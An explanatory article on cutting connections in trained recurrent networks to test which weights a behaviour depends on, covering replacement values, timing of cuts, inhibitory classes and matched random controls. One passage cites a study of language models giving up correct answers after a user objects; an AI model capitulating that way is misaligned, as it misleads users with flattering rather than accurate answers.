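# Cutting connections in trained recurrent networks to find which weights a behaviour depends on

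## What does it mean to cut a connection in a trained recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network is a computer model, built from many simple units, that takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. Each new state depends partly on the old one, so the network can respond to what came earlier, such as the first half of a sentence. Engineers have used these networks to process speech and text, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network performs its task. These strengths form a table of numbers, often hundreds of thousands of them, and nothing in the table marks which ones the performance depends on.

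One way to find out which weights a behaviour depends on is to disable a set of connections in the trained network and run the task again without retraining. Researchers call this a cut, a lesion or an ablation. Graph theory offers one way to choose the set, called the minimum cut. Of all the sets of connections whose removal leaves no path from a chosen source to a chosen target, the minimum cut has the smallest total capacity.

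### The update rule

A simple recurrent network computes its state with one equation:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, $x_t$ is the list of input numbers at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the state, a list with one activity value per unit. The square matrix $W$ holds the recurrent weights, which connect the units from one time step to the next, and $U$ holds the weights from the inputs to the units. The function $f$ acts on each unit's total separately. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each total. A second equation, the readout, turns the state into an output, $y_t = g(V h_t)$, where $V$ holds the readout weights and $g$ depends on the task. When the network chooses between actions, $g$ usually converts scores into probabilities.

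*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) describes a network with this update rule that was trained to move along a simulated track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to track its position by adding up its speed. It had 512 units, and so 512 × 512 = 262,144 recurrent weights. Its readout was longer than the one above, with four further layers leading to a "stop" and a "go" unit.

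For a single unit $i$ the rule reads

$$h_i(t) = f\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, h_j(t-1) + \sum_k U_{ik}\, x_k(t)\Big)$$

The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection to unit $i$ from unit $j$, so the row gives the receiver and the column the sender. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, call this the "to-from" convention and warn that many authors use the reverse. Cutting the connection from $j$ to $i$ means removing the term $W_{ij} h_j(t-1)$ from the sum, most simply by setting $W_{ij}$ to zero. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions will cut the connection from $i$ to $j$ instead.

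### The folded and the unrolled graph

Draw a dot for every unit and an arrow from $j$ to $i$ wherever $W_{ij}$ is not zero, and the matrix becomes a directed graph. Drawn once, with its loops, this is the folded graph. Take three ReLU units with hand-picked weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The folded graph has four arrows: 1→2, 2→2, 2→3 and 3→1, the last with a negative weight. Input enters at unit 1 with weight 1, and the output is the activity of unit 3. The network stores whether a pulse has arrived. A pulse of size 1 at the first step activates unit 1 and then unit 2. The self-connection 2→2 keeps unit 2 active, so unit 3 is active from step 3 onwards. The negative connection from unit 3 then holds unit 1 at zero, so a second pulse has no effect.

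| Activity of units 1, 2, 3 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Connection 2→2 cut | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The unrolled graph shows the same network with a copy of the three units for each time step. Each arrow runs from a unit at one step to a unit at the next, so no loops remain. A ten-step trial gives 30 dots and 36 arrows, four for each of the nine gaps between steps. The 36 arrows share four weights, because the network uses the same $W$ at every step. Lipton and colleagues describe the unrolled network as a deep network with one layer per time step and shared weights.

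Because the network reuses the same weights at every step, setting $W_{22}$ to zero deletes all nine copies of the arrow 2→2, and the memory never forms. Deleting only the copy between steps 4 and 5 would be a different experiment, because it would interrupt the connection only briefly. The output would stay at 1 through step 5 and drop to 0 at step 6.

A cut lasts for the whole trial, but its effects may show only at certain moments. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, retrained a recurrent model of making tea and coffee twelve times from different starting weights, then severed each recurrent connection with a probability of 5%. The severed connections were absent for all 37 steps of making coffee, but errors tended to fall around steps 10–11, 21–22 and 32–33, when the model had just finished adding the coffee, sugar or cream and had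 to move on to something else. At those points the current scene gives less information about what comes next, and the model has to rely more on its record of what it has already done.

### Cutting a connection and silencing a unit

Many experiments remove whole units, which is much coarser than cutting single connections. Silencing unit 2 in the example removes the second row and second column of $W$, which contain three of the four connections. In a network of $n$ units, the row and column contain $2n-1$ weights, or 1,023 when $n = 512$. Silencing the unit also removes its input and readout weights. If the behaviour then fails, the experimenter knows that something passing through the unit mattered, but not which connection carried it.

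Guest and colleagues define unit ablation as setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no influence on the rest of the network, whatever input it receives. Hawes and Nolan ablated units in two ways. The first set the unit's entry in $h_t$ to zero, which removed it from both the recurrent loop and the readout. The second zeroed only its recurrent output, a single column of $W$, and left its connections to the output layers intact. They then measured how far the most likely stopping point moved along the track. The second method is closer to a connection cut, and it separates a unit's role in the recurrent computation from its direct effect on the action.

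### The behaviour score

The behaviour score is the number used to judge whether a cut harmed the behaviour under test, such as accuracy or reward on a stated set of trials. The set of trials matters as much as the measure. For the three-unit network, the score could be the share of ten-step trials that end with an output of exactly 1. If every trial has a single pulse, cutting 3→1 leaves the score at 100%. If every trial also has a second pulse at step 6, the same cut lets that pulse through, so the output ends at 2 and the score falls to zero.

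How much damage a cut seems to do can also depend on the scoring rule. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes a recurrent network that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used to model reading in 1991. It turned the letters of 40 short words into patterns over 68 features of meaning, and a loop through 60 "clean-up" units pulled a roughly right pattern towards the exact one. Hinton and Shallice counted a response only if the pattern was close enough to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other. With every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units removed, the network got 40% of its responses right by that rule. But on the trials where it gave no countable response, 91.7% of the patterns were still nearest to the correct category of word, against 20% by chance. The network therefore shows heavy damage when scored on naming words, but rather little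 when scored on sorting them into categories.

### Necessary and sufficient

A set of connections is necessary for a behaviour if removing only that set makes the behaviour fail, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when all other connections are removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the two terms in much the same way for components of any kind.

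On single-pulse trials, the connection 2→2 is necessary, because the memory fades at once without it. It is not sufficient, because on its own it has no signal to hold. If we add a fourth unit with its own copies of unit 2's three connections, and count a trial as correct when the output ends above zero, either route can hold the memory without the other. Each route is then sufficient but not necessary. Because of this kind of redundancy, a cut with no effect does not prove that the connection is unused.

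Most measured examples come from transformers, which have no recurrent matrix of this kind and are the architecture behind most language models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of the connections that four models use to handle animacy, the difference between living and lifeless things. Disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than a tenth of the behaviour in every model, so those connections were necessary. They seem far from sufficient, though, because the sets of connections that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large and spread out.

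In practice, sufficiency and necessity come in degrees. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, looked for the neurons that lead a small language model to continue a sentence about a hungry boy with "eat". Eleven neurons alone gave 95% of the word's original probability, and zeroing them still left 20%. The set is close to sufficient and mostly necessary, and whether it counts as either depends on the threshold chosen.

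Neuroscientists often call a circuit "sufficient" for a behaviour if switching it on produces the behaviour. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* uses the word this way, as does *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, which calls the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, sufficient for retrieving a memory even though several studies had argued that retrieval does not require it. Activating a region while the rest of the brain keeps running is a weaker test than keeping the region and removing everything else.

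### Why intervene at all?

Recording activity is easier than cutting connections, but it can mislead. If we add a unit to the three-unit network that receives from unit 2 with weight 1 and sends to nothing, its activity matches the output at every step, yet removing it doesn't change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the general point using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Observation shows whether two things vary together, which they may do because of a common cause, while intervention shows whether changing one changes the other.

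In the trained track-running network, Hawes and Nolan found that units with similar activity could differ markedly in their effect on where the network stopped. Manipulating fewer than 2% of the units was enough to shift the stopping place predictably when they picked units by measured effect on behaviour, but they had to manipulate more when they picked units by how strongly each contributed to the main patterns of activity. Joshi and colleagues hold, however, that an intervention supports a claim about the conditions tested and does not single out the altered part as *the* mechanism.

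### From brain lesions to damaged networks

The method comes from neurology. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost the power of speech and found damage in the left frontal cortex. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, lesions became the gold standard for showing that a region is necessary, until evidence that different systems can produce the same behaviour weakened the inference. Lashley (1930) had raised doubts much earlier in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, which described rats with straight cuts that severed the connections between areas of the cortex. Symptoms were rare unless the cut also destroyed a good deal of tissue, and the most capable animal Lashley had studied had such a cut along the whole length of each hemisphere.

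Artificial networks let researchers repeat such experiments with exact control over the damage. Plaut and Shallice recount that in 1986 Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski removed single units from a network that linked 20 written words to their meanings. The network got 1.4% of responses wrong, and in 59% of those errors it produced the exact meaning of another word. The 1991 reading network added the clean-up units, and Hinton and Shallice cut connections between its groups of units as well as removing units. When they damaged the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, compared with 34% for the next best category. This effect disappeared in a second copy of the network trained from different starting weights, so a lesion result may apply only to the trained network that produced it.

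Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) applied the technique to robot control in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. They studied a controller that steers a metal loop along a bent wire, using five separately trained copies. In each copy, they split the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed each group in turn, and compared the steering commands for a fixed set of images. Removing a given group shifted the commands in a consistent direction across images, and no single removal eliminated an action. The study provides little evidence about single recurrent connections, because the controller was a feed-forward image network and the cuts removed whole groups of neurons.

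A later robot study, *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026), departs from a plain cut by scrambling the weights of chosen neurons while the robot went on learning a new behaviour. This tests how well the network can adapt after damage, but does not show what the finished network relied on. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) is closer to a plain cut. It removed named groups of connections from a simulated memory system, left the neurons and all other connections in place, and reran every test on each damaged version, about 12,000 trials in all.

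## How is a cut made, and what replaces the lost signal?

When a cut sets $W_{ij}$ to zero, unit $i$ receives zero in place of the signal from unit $j$, and zero can itself mean something to the network. In the three-unit network that stores whether a pulse has arrived, zero activity in unit 2 means that no pulse has come. Cutting 2→2 makes every trial end as if there had been no pulse, so the network still gets all the pulse-free trials right. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, likewise argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value in these larger networks.

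### Choosing a replacement

An experimenter can delete the signal, scale it down, or replace it with another. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from another trial. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the network's performance least.

The table shows each method applied to 2→2. Half of the ten-step trials begin with a pulse and the rest have none. The correct final output is 1 if there was a pulse and 0 otherwise.

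| Signal through 2→2 | Question it answers | Output after a pulse | Output without a pulse | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Can the behaviour do without everything the connection supplies? | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half strength | What happens as the connection weakens? | 0.008 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average for that step | Does the signal have to vary between trials? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Taken from a random trial | Does the signal have to match the current trial? | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
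| Best constant | How well can the rest of the network do with no information from the connection? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Replacing the signal with a constant $c$ has the same effect as setting the weight to zero and adding $c$ to unit $i$'s bias. Mean and optimal ablation of a connection are therefore ordinary cuts with a corrected bias, unless the experimenter uses a different average for each time step.

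Replacing a cut connection's signal with its average matters when the connection supplies a steady drive. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies transformers, splits a component's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A connection that only keeps its receiving unit above threshold will therefore look essential under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the unit needs the drive but gets no information about the trial from it.

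According to Li and Janson, a replacement can harm the network by deleting information it was using and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, as the zero in the example does, or produce a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. On average, no replacement chosen without regard to the input, even a random one, does better than the best single constant.

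Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the replacement values. However, optimal ablation requires a search for new constants for each set of connections, and this search adapts the network slightly to the damage. A connection that the trained network relies on for steady input may then look unimportant.

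### How much the choice changes the result

The choice of replacement can matter more when testing whether a circuit is sufficient, which means replacing almost everything outside it, than when testing whether components are necessary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both tests for transformers. When the experimenters removed components, the results of zero, mean and resample ablation differed by at most seven percentage points. When they kept only the chosen circuit and replaced the rest, the model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but in 3% with resampled values. The zeros also removed components that opposed the prediction, which made the circuit look more sufficient than it was.

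Replacing a weight with an average weight is different from replacing its signal with an average signal. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing weights with setting them to the mean of the whole weight matrix and found nearly the same results. This is unsurprising because positive and negative weights largely cancelled, leaving a mean close to zero. By contrast, a ReLU unit's activity is never negative, so its average can be far from zero, and mean ablation of the signal can give a very different result from deletion.

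Scaling a signal to several strengths gives more information than deleting it once. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict, then moved those neurons' activity between its value for a true statement and its value for the matching false one. A "dose" of 1 left the activity unchanged, 0 set it to the midpoint, and −1 swapped in the opposite value. Zero, mean and resample ablation also correspond to doses on this scale, but the dose varies with the prompt and the experimenter does not choose it.

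Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 68 components, 52 were "counterweights", which opposed the verdict more strongly as the main signal grew. A single deletion reduces this opposition, which looks like the counterweight repairing the damage. The relationship was linear only for doses between −1 and 1. A recurrent weight's effect compounds from step to step, so there is no reason to expect it to be linear.

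### Errors that return at every step

The simplest recurrent memory is one unit that feeds back to itself:

$$h_{t+1} = w h_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h_n = w^n h_0$$

With $w = 1$ the unit holds its value indefinitely. With $w = 0.95$ it loses 5% per step, so about 8% of the value remains after 50 steps ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$). A weight of 0.99 would leave 61% after 50 steps, while a weight of 0.5 leaves less than 1% after seven. Halving this connection is therefore almost as destructive as deleting it. Strengthening it also distorts the stored value, since a weight of 1.05 multiplies it by more than 11 over 50 steps.

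A poor replacement for an incoming signal builds up in the same way. Suppose that the memory unit also receives a signal $s_t$ that averages 0.02, and that its bias of −0.02 cancels this average:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t - 0.02$$

If we cut the incoming connection and replace its signal with zero, the unit loses 0.02 at every step, and a stored value of 1 falls to zero after 50 steps. If we replace the signal with its mean, the stored value stays at 1. Using zero erases the stored value even though the connection carried no information about it. In a feed-forward network that used the connection once, the same mistake would produce an error of 0.02.

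For a whole network, the Jacobian describes how errors spread. This is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. If $a_i(t)$ is the total input to unit $i$, its entries are

$$J_{ij}(t) = \frac{\partial h_i(t)}{\partial h_j(t-1)} = f'(a_i(t))\,W_{ij}$$

*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) multiplies these matrices together to follow a disturbance from step $k$ to a later step $t$:

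$$\delta h_t \approx J(t)\,J(t-1)\cdots J(k+1)\,\delta h_k$$

In the memory unit every Jacobian is $w$, so their product is $w^{t-k}$. A lasting cut adds a new disturbance at each step, so the error at the end of the trial is roughly the sum of these disturbances, each multiplied by the product of the Jacobians from its step to the end. The formula holds only while the disturbances are small.

The replacement also has to be applied again at every step. *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population in Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) describes scripts that reset the outputs of chosen units to zero, or in one model to a constant, on each pass through the loop. Resampling usually substitutes a recording from the intact network. The recording stays the same even though the rest of the damaged network may drift from its normal activity, so the parts of the network can end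 up in a combination that no real trial would produce.

### When a cut disrupts the whole network

Training shapes a network's responses to the states it passes through while doing the task. A cut can push it into other states, where its responses are largely accidental. When we cut 3→1 in the three-unit network and sent in a second pulse, the output rose to 2, although the intact network only produced 0 or 1. A later layer trained on 0 and 1 might respond unpredictably to a 2. A low behaviour score would then show that the network had left its normal range, but would be weak evidence of what the cut connection carried.

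Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, looked at the state as well as the output, which helps to tell these cases apart. They trained recurrent networks, with only random noise as input, to imitate a process that jumps at random between hidden conditions, each with its own output probabilities. In the version with two conditions, the state circled between two regions where it moved slowly, and two groups of three "kick neurons" started the jumps between them.

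Torre and colleagues multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise-driven input that reached them by a factor between 0 and 2. At 0, the state stayed trapped in its current region, and the Jacobians showed that the circular motion had collapsed and the network settled at a single resting point. At 2, the circular motion survived, but the state overshot its target region. The failure at 0 was fairly specific, because the same treatment of neurons outside the circuit left jumps between regions intact, and silencing the kick neurons had the same effect as cutting off their noise-driven input.

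*Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* similarly reports that, in networks trained to make perceptual decisions, the structure of the dynamics accounts for how much an inactivation harms the network. The number of units or connections removed therefore predicts the damage poorly, which is one reason to compare a cut with matched random cuts.

### Cutting for part of a trial

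A lasting cut may disrupt the network early in a trial and impair everything that follows. To find out when a connection matters, an experimenter can disable it for a few steps and then restore it. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) set connections to zero only during chosen parts of the trial, using networks trained to reproduce the brain activity of mice comparing two tones.

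*Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (2021) describes a similar test on units. The experimenters silenced selected units only in the last 650 milliseconds of each trial, when the network had to judge whether two stimuli matched. They then repeated the test, silencing only units with no direct connection to the output, because a drop in performance could otherwise have meant only that the output had lost some of its input.

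*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) and *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026), both workshop papers, combine temporary ablation with Jacobians. The method first disables neurons during limited time windows to find those the task depends on. It then linearises the network around its actual path by computing the Jacobian at each step, to estimate how strongly the neurons influence one another at that moment. The weights stay fixed, but this "effective connectivity" changes because each weight is multiplied by the activation function's slope, $f'(a_i(t))$. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent, so its incoming connections switch on and off with it.

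The 2025 paper tested the method on two tasks with known mechanisms. The first used a ring attractor, a network whose units form a circle and store a direction as a bump of activity. The method recovered the circuits that held the bump still, moved it smoothly round the ring and made it jump. The second task was to infer the hidden state of a random process, and the circuits the method found did as well as the full network. The experimenters then applied the method to networks that had to store a value and update it according to context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuits, and inhibitory neurons also contributed when the stored value switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and a separate gating circuit rearranged its effective connections.

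In the 2026 paper, the method again recovered known circuits with high precision, and was more robust than choosing neurons by correlation. The researchers also applied it to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on recordings from the Allen Institute. In these networks, it identified VIP neurons, which inhibit other inhibitory cells in the visual cortex, as contributors to the response to unexpected images.

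Both papers offer good evidence about when particular neurons matter. Their maps of connections are less direct evidence, because a Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change and a cut is often a large one. In the three-unit network, if a second pulse of size 0.8 arrives while unit 3 is active, the total input to unit 1 is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. Unit 1 is silent, so its slope is zero and the Jacobian gives the connection 3→1 no influence. But cutting that connection lets the whole pulse through.

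### Deleting whole classes of connections

Some of the clearest connection cuts come from networks in which each unit either excites or inhibits all its targets, as most real neurons do. These networks have four classes of connection, usually written E→E, E→I, I→E and I→I, with the sender first.

Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, deleted each class completely. Their networks had 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units and learned to produce a rising output timed to an interval of either 3 or 6 seconds. A continuous input signalled the interval in one task, and a brief cue did in the other. They trained 20 networks on each task.

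Deleting every E→E connection did little harm in the first task and no significant harm to performance in the second, even though 25,600 of the 40,000 possible connections are E→E. Deleting any other class did much more damage, and deleting I→E connections caused the largest timing errors. But I→E connections were also the densest and, on average, the strongest. Some of the effect of deleting them may therefore come from the total weight removed, or from a general loss of control over excitation, since inhibition often keeps such networks stable.

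Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026), in *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, made finer cuts. Disinhibition occurs when one inhibitory unit suppresses another, releasing the units the second was inhibiting. Each network had 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory units. It received two stimuli, separated by a delay, and a cue that set the rule. Under the "pro" rule, the correct output was +1 if the stimuli matched and −1 if they did not. The "anti" rule reversed these outputs. Aquino and colleagues trained 20 networks to more than 95% accuracy on this task, and another 20 to more than 85% on a harder version with two streams of stimuli.

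They then sorted the units by the cue they responded to and halved the weights between chosen groups. In one example network, they weakened the inhibition onto inhibitory units that responded more strongly to the "anti" cue. The network then tended to follow the "pro" rule whichever cue it received. General disruption is unlikely to explain this result, because the network could still compare the stimuli and had lost only the instruction about which rule to follow.

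Across all 20 networks, halving the strength of I→I connections between units that preferred the same cue impaired performance under both rules. Halving the strength of those between units with opposite preferences impaired performance under one rule more than the other. Weakening I→E connections also caused significant losses, while weakening E→I connections had a modest effect and weakening E→E connections had almost none. The number of connections in each class cannot explain the result, because I→I connections were the fewest, though their strength might still play a part.

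Aquino and colleagues removed connections completely in only one experiment, using networks with a 200-unit sensory module that received the stimuli and an 800-unit module that received the cue. After they removed all I→I connections inside the sensory module, a classifier was much worse at decoding the cue from that module's activity. This shows that the module lost information about the cue, but doesn't show whether behaviour got worse. In a separate test, halving cue-selective I→I connections within the larger module severely impaired performance.

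In both studies, E→E connections mattered least, but the studies differed in which inhibitory connections mattered most. Zhou and colleagues deleted whole classes of connections in timing networks, while Aquino and colleagues mostly halved selected connections in networks that had to switch between rules. The difference in results could come from the tasks or from how the cuts were made, and making both kinds of cut in the same trained networks would help show which.

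## What comparisons show that the chosen connections are special?

Most networks get worse when they lose many connections, so a drop in the behaviour score is only weak evidence that the behaviour depends on the particular connections removed. In the three-unit network, cutting 1→2 or 2→3 does as much harm on single-pulse trials as cutting 2→2, although only 2→2 holds the memory.

Larger networks can be just as fragile. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, trained 24 fully connected recurrent networks, three on each of eight cognitive tasks, and removed 10% to 80% of the recurrent weights without retraining. Performance fell to near chance even at low levels of removal when they chose the weights at random, but stayed well above chance with 60% gone when they removed the weakest weights first. So if a network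 fails after someone cuts a large set of weights for a good theoretical reason, that does little to support the theory, because a random cut of the same size might also have made the network fail.

A behaviour depends especially on a set of connections if removing them harms the behaviour much more than removing comparable connections does. The main difficulty is deciding which connections count as comparable.

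### Matched random cuts and the permutation test

A matched random cut removes randomly selected connections that match the tested set in number and, where possible, in strength and position. Random cuts vary in how much harm they do, so the experimenter needs many of them, all scored on the same trials as the cut to the tested set.

Suppose that cutting 40 chosen connections lowers accuracy from 95% to 60%, a loss of 35 points. The experimenter restores the network, cuts 40 matched random connections, records the loss, and repeats this until there are 999 random cuts. Three of them cost 35 points or more. With $b$ for the number of random cuts that do at least as much harm and $w$ for the total number of random cuts, the p-value is

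$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1} = \frac{3+1}{999+1} = 0.004$$

If the chosen set were just another draw from the same pool, it would rank among the four most harmful of 1,000 cuts only 0.4% of the time. The formula for this percentage adds one to both the number of random cuts at least as harmful as the chosen cut and the total number of random cuts, so that the chosen cut counts as a member of the pool. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, including that no draw repeats another draw or the original.

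Without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, the p-value is 3/999, or 0.003, and it is zero whenever no random cut matches the chosen one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) notes that a complete list of arrangements always includes the original, so the true value can't be zero. Omitting the added 1s understates p by about one divided by the number of draws, which matters most when there are few draws. Hawes and Nolan, for example, averaged their control with randomly selected neurons over five random seeds. Five draws give a rough average, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17.

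A small p-value can accompany a slight difference in harm, because it reflects the chosen cut's rank among the random cuts. If nearly all the random cuts lower performance by 30 to 34 points, a chosen cut that lowers it by 35 is hardly special. Researchers should therefore report the typical loss under random cuts alongside the p-value.

Trying many candidate sets and reporting only the most harmful one also distorts the test. With 50 independent candidates and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one passes by luck is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, searched language models for activity that predicts whether a model will give up a correct answer after a user objects. In the smallest model, the best of 336 components scored 0.742, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But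 when they shuffled the outcomes and kept the best score from each shuffle, about one shuffle in twenty did as well. A study that cuts connections can run a similar check by comparing the most harmful of its 50 chosen sets with the most harmful of 50 random sets, and redrawing the random sets many times.

### What the match has to cover

Many studies match random cuts to the chosen cuts only by the number of connections, which is the easiest property to match. Connection strength matters too, because a method that favours strong weights will disrupt the behaviour more than the same number of random cuts simply by removing more weight.

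In Senthil and Chaudhuri's experiments, much of the harm from random cuts came from weakening the recurrent input as a whole. Averaged over all levels of removal, random cuts left about 9% of the original performance, but strengthening the surviving connections to make up for the lost weight raised the average to 65%. When they removed the weakest weights instead, the same strengthening lowered the average from 69% to 8%, probably because the strong survivors needed little compensation. Matching the random cut to the chosen one in strength is therefore safer than adjusting the network afterwards. For each chosen connection, the experimenter can pick another at random with the same sign and a similar weight.

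A connection with a large weight carries little signal if the sending unit has low activity. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, estimates how heavily a network uses a connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the sending unit's average activity. A comparison could match the chosen connections with others on this product instead of on weight.

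Another option is to divide the harm by the amount of weight removed. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports both the raw harm and a figure of this kind for recurrent networks of 64 units, though it removes patterns of weights instead of single connections. Division works well only if harm grows in proportion to the weight removed. Halving a memory unit's self-connection does almost as much harm as deleting the connection, so halving would appear nearly twice as harmful per unit of weight removed.

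A random cut that matches the chosen cut in the number and strength of its connections can still be a misleading comparison if those connections are in different parts of the network. In Zhou and colleagues' timing networks, random cuts drawn from the whole matrix would consist mostly of excitatory-to-excitatory (E→E) connections, which mattered little, so almost any set of inhibitory connections would look special by comparison. Drawing the random cut from the same class of connection, or from connections between the same groups of units, avoids this problem.

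The last property is the number of connections that each unit loses. If most of the 40 chosen connections leave the same two or three units, the cut nearly silences those units, while a random cut takes one or two connections from each of many. The chosen cut may then do more harm because those units matter, regardless of which of their connections it removes. To control for this, the experimenter can take two connections in the chosen set, a→b and c→d, and replace them with a→d and c→b, if both exist in the network and neither is already in the set. After many such swaps, every unit loses as many incoming and outgoing connections as before, but the pairings differ. If all 40 connections leave a single unit, swapping changes nothing, so this comparison cannot distinguish the effect of losing those particular connections from the effect of disrupting the unit.

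### How stricter comparisons removed the fly brain's advantage

Dhiman applied the same kind of swap to a whole network, to test whether a fruit fly's wiring helps a recurrent network learn. The study involved no lesions, but it shows how much a loose comparison can mislead. The network had 45,669 units and 1,513,231 connections, and was trained to report the direction of a moving edge. The first comparison network had the same number of units, connections and self-connections, but was otherwise wired at random. After five training steps, the error was 0.514 for the fly-wired network and 0.698 for the random one, and the fly-wired network's average activity was about a third of the random network's.

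However, both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random initialization, the fly-wired network lost its advantage, and the random network's error was lower by 0.002. The random network was still slightly more active. Dhiman then replaced the random network with a rewired graph in which every unit kept its original number of incoming and outgoing connections, and the fly-wired network was slightly more active. Five rewired graphs, each tested with three random seeds, gave the same result.

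The result for error is stronger, since even the loosely matched graph did as well as the fly's wiring once both started on equal terms. The result for activity is weaker because it depends on the rewired graphs, which were only partly random. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps per graph, which could move at most 500,000 connections, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. The runs also covered only five or ten training steps, so a difference could still emerge later.

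### Other highly ranked connections: the animacy circuit

If cutting the chosen connections disrupts the behaviour more than cutting random ones, that may show only that the ranking method is better than chance. A harder comparison uses other connections that the same method ranked highly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports such a comparison in four transformers, and the design would carry over to recurrent networks.

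The experimenters used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". They scored the behaviour as the model's average preference for animate nouns over inanimate ones as the next word. They used 500 pairs to rank the connections by estimated effect on this score. They then disabled the top 20 connections on at least 3,800 other pairs, replacing each connection's signal with the one from the partner sentence. For comparison, they disabled successive bands of 20 connections from ranks 21 to 200, and 100 random sets of 20 from the same range.

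| Share of the behaviour left after cutting | Top 20 | Most harmful band | Most harmful of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.4% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 58.3% | 74.9% |

In every model, cutting the top 20 connections did more harm than cutting any of the random sets, which gives p = 1/101 (about 0.01) for each. The size of the gap is more persuasive than the p-value. But the random sets were only the same size as the top 20 and weren't matched for position in the network. One of the highest-scoring connections ran from the input to a first-layer processing block, and a cut so close to the input could damage much more than the handling of animacy. The experiment also used only sentence pairs that the model already handled correctly, about half of the total, so the result doesn't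 explain the model's failures.

### Whole sets and single connections: Circuit Condensation

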